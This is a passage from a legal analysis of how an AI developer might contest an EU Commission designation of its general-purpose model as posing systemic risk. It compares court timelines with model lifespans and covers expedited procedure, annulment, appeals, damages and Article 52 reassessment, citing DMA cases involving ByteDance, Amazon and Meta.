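| Amazon | 5 July 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 28 months | Pending |
| Meta | November 2023 | 3 June 2026 | 30–31 months | None known |

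Many AI models do not stay in commercial use that long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, about 25 months later. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after its release. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers less than five months after releasing it.

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and the Commission notifies it of a designation on 1 March. The developer sues on the last possible day, 11 May. If the case takes as long as Amazon's, judgment comes in September 2029. If the model stays in use for two years, the developer retires it in January 2029, before the General Court rules and well before any appeal ends.

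A designation can carry over to later versions from the same pre-training run, so a developer that keeps updating an old base model has more to gain from a late judgment than a developer that trains a new base model every year.

ByteDance got its judgment much sooner because it asked for the expedited procedure, as the Court of Justice of the European Union notes. A company makes this request in a separate document when it files its action. If the court agrees, it gives the case priority and usually allows only one written pleading from each side. In the example above, a case that took eight months would end in January 2028, while the model was still on the market.

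The expedited procedure suits a developer with a few clear legal objections, such as that the Commission never compared its model with the most advanced ones. It is less suitable for a long dispute over test logs and expert reports, since the developer may get no chance to reply in writing to the Commission's technical defence. It can also weaken a request for interim measures. When considering whether ByteDance could wait for the main judgment, the President noted that the court had already agreed to speed up the case.

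The time saved can also be lost on appeal. ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024 (Pingen, *DMA*, 2024), and the Court of Justice has now had the case more than three times as long as the General Court did.

### What annulment changes

If the developer wins, the designation is void from the date the Commission adopted it, so in law the developer never had the duties that depended on it. Annulment does not refund what the developer spent on compliance, and the Commission's staff will still know what they learned.

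A fine for breaching those duties would lose its basis too, but the developer should challenge the fine separately and before the deadline. In *AssiDomän Kraft* (1999), the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to reconsider fines on Swedish pulp producers that had not sued, even though other producers had won the *Wood Pulp* case.

Under Article 266 TFEU, the Commission must take the measures needed to comply with both the judgment's result and the reasoning that supports it. It may adopt a new decision if it can correct the fault. If it failed to hear the developer about a test, for example, it can usually return to that stage, hear the developer and decide again. If the judges found that the model's capabilities fall outside the legal definition, the Commission cannot correct the fault by redrafting the decision.

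The delay may help the developer at this point. A model close to the leaders in 2027 could be far behind them by late 2029, and the Commission would then have no grounds based on capabilities for designating it again. A designation based on the number of business users could be easier to repeat.

A developer that overturns the rejection of its rebuttal gains less. The Commission must reconsider the developer's arguments, but the compute presumption still applies in the meantime. The developer escapes the extra duties only if the Commission then accepts the arguments, or if the judgment leaves it no lawful reason to reject them.

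Judges can also keep an annulled decision in force temporarily. The General Court did this in the cases on DSA supervisory fees, where the Commission had put its counting method in the wrong kind of act. The court had found no fault with TikTok's obligation to pay a fee as such. An immediate refund to TikTok and the other companies might have left the Commission without money for supervision, and it could not set new fees until it had adopted a delegated act. The court therefore kept the fee decision in effect until the Commission had complied with the judgment, for at most 12 months after the judgment became final. An appeal can postpone that date considerably.

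In a designation case, the Commission could ask for the same treatment by arguing that an unsupervised model might endanger the public. That request would be reasonable if the decision had a procedural fault and the evidence of danger was strong. It would be much weaker if the Commission had never shown that the model met the legal conditions, because the developer would remain bound by duties that might never have applied to it.

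A win can have little practical effect. A Commission spokesperson called the impact of Meta's win "limited" because Facebook Marketplace had already lost its gatekeeper status in April 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). The judgment still removed Meta's duties for the earlier period, which would matter if the Commission wanted to penalise its conduct during those months.

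### Appeals

Either side has two months and ten days from notification of the General Court's judgment to appeal on points of law. An appeal does not suspend the judgment, so a developer that wins is normally free of the designation at once, unless the court has kept the decision's effects in force or the Commission obtains interim measures. A developer that loses must keep complying.

If the Court of Justice finds a legal error, it can decide the case itself, as it did against Crédit lyonnais, or send it back to the General Court. It would be more likely to send back a dispute about capabilities if the General Court had annulled the designation on one ground without examining the technical arguments. The developer could then win in the General Court, lose on appeal and have to argue the rest of its case years after the designation.

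### The narrow route to damages

EU judges refuse most requests for interim measures on the assumption that a company can claim compensation later. Such claims seldom succeed. Under Article 340 TFEU and the case law, the company must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. In Amazon's case, the Court of Justice acknowledged that damages claims are always uncertain but held that this uncertainty alone does not make a financial loss irreparable.

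The closest examples are merger cases. In 2002 the tour operator Airtours, later called MyTravel, persuaded the court to overturn the Commission's ban on its purchase of a rival. It then claimed damages and lost in 2008, because the Commission's errors in a complex economic assessment were not serious enough to make the EU liable. The court wanted the Commission to be able to make difficult decisions without fear of paying for every mistake. A developer that proves a manifest error in a finding about its model's capabilities would probably be refused damages for the same reason.

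UPS had a clearer breach to rely on, since the Commission had withheld the final version of its econometric model. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion for the lost merger with TNT. In 2022 the General Court accepted that the breach was sufficiently serious but dismissed the claim because UPS had not proved that the breach caused the loss. One reason was that UPS had dropped its bid as soon as the Commission prohibited the merger.

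A developer would find it easier to show that a designation caused some of its losses, such as the fee for an outside evaluation it would not otherwise have commissioned. It would struggle to show that the designation drove away customers who left while a stronger rival model was coming onto the market. The ground for annulment also matters, because EU courts do not hold the EU liable solely for failing to give adequate reasons for a decision. A win like Meta's on Marketplace would therefore be a poor basis for damages unless the developer could prove another breach.

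A developer that may want compensation should record the cost of each extra duty from the day of the designation. It has five years to bring a claim.

### Suing or asking for reassessment

The Commission can also end a designation itself. From six months after a designation under Article 52(4), the provider may request a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. Under Article 52(5), as published by the Commission, the Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model, and the article sets no deadline for its answer. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

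As worded, this right does not cover a model designated under Article 52(1) because its provider had failed to notify the Commission. That provider could still send the Commission new evidence and rely on the general principle that an authority must reconsider a continuing measure when important facts change. The Commission must also keep its list of systemic-risk models up to date, which it could hardly do if it ignored such evidence.

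Reassessment is the better route when the decision was correct at first but circumstances have changed. The most likely reason is that other developers have released much stronger models. The request should compare the designated model with them under the same test conditions and show that the other Annex XIII criteria no longer support designation. Removing a dangerous capability or losing most business users could also count as a new reason. A change of this kind can bring results sooner than a judgment. The Commission withdrew Marketplace's status about 19 months after designation, while the court took almost 33 months.

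A lawsuit is necessary when the decision was wrong from the start, because an error that already existed on the day of the designation is not a new reason, however serious. Suing makes particular sense if the Commission is likely to use the same method on the developer's next models, or if a fine may follow. In either case, the judgment can still be useful after the developer has retired the model.

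A developer can use both routes. In the example above, it would sue by 11 May 2027 and could request a reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission then withdrew the designation only for the future, the developer could argue, as Meta did, that it still had an interest in a ruling on the earlier period. Its arguments to the court and the Commission should be consistent. Telling the Commission that the model has recently fallen behind the leading models would suggest that it once matched them, which would weaken a claim in court that it never did. The request should therefore say that the new evidence would remove any basis for the designation even if the original decision had been right.

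Some developers will have little reason to do either. If a replacement from a new pre-training run is only a few months away and will clearly be among the most advanced models, its provider will have the same duties again whatever happens to the old designation.
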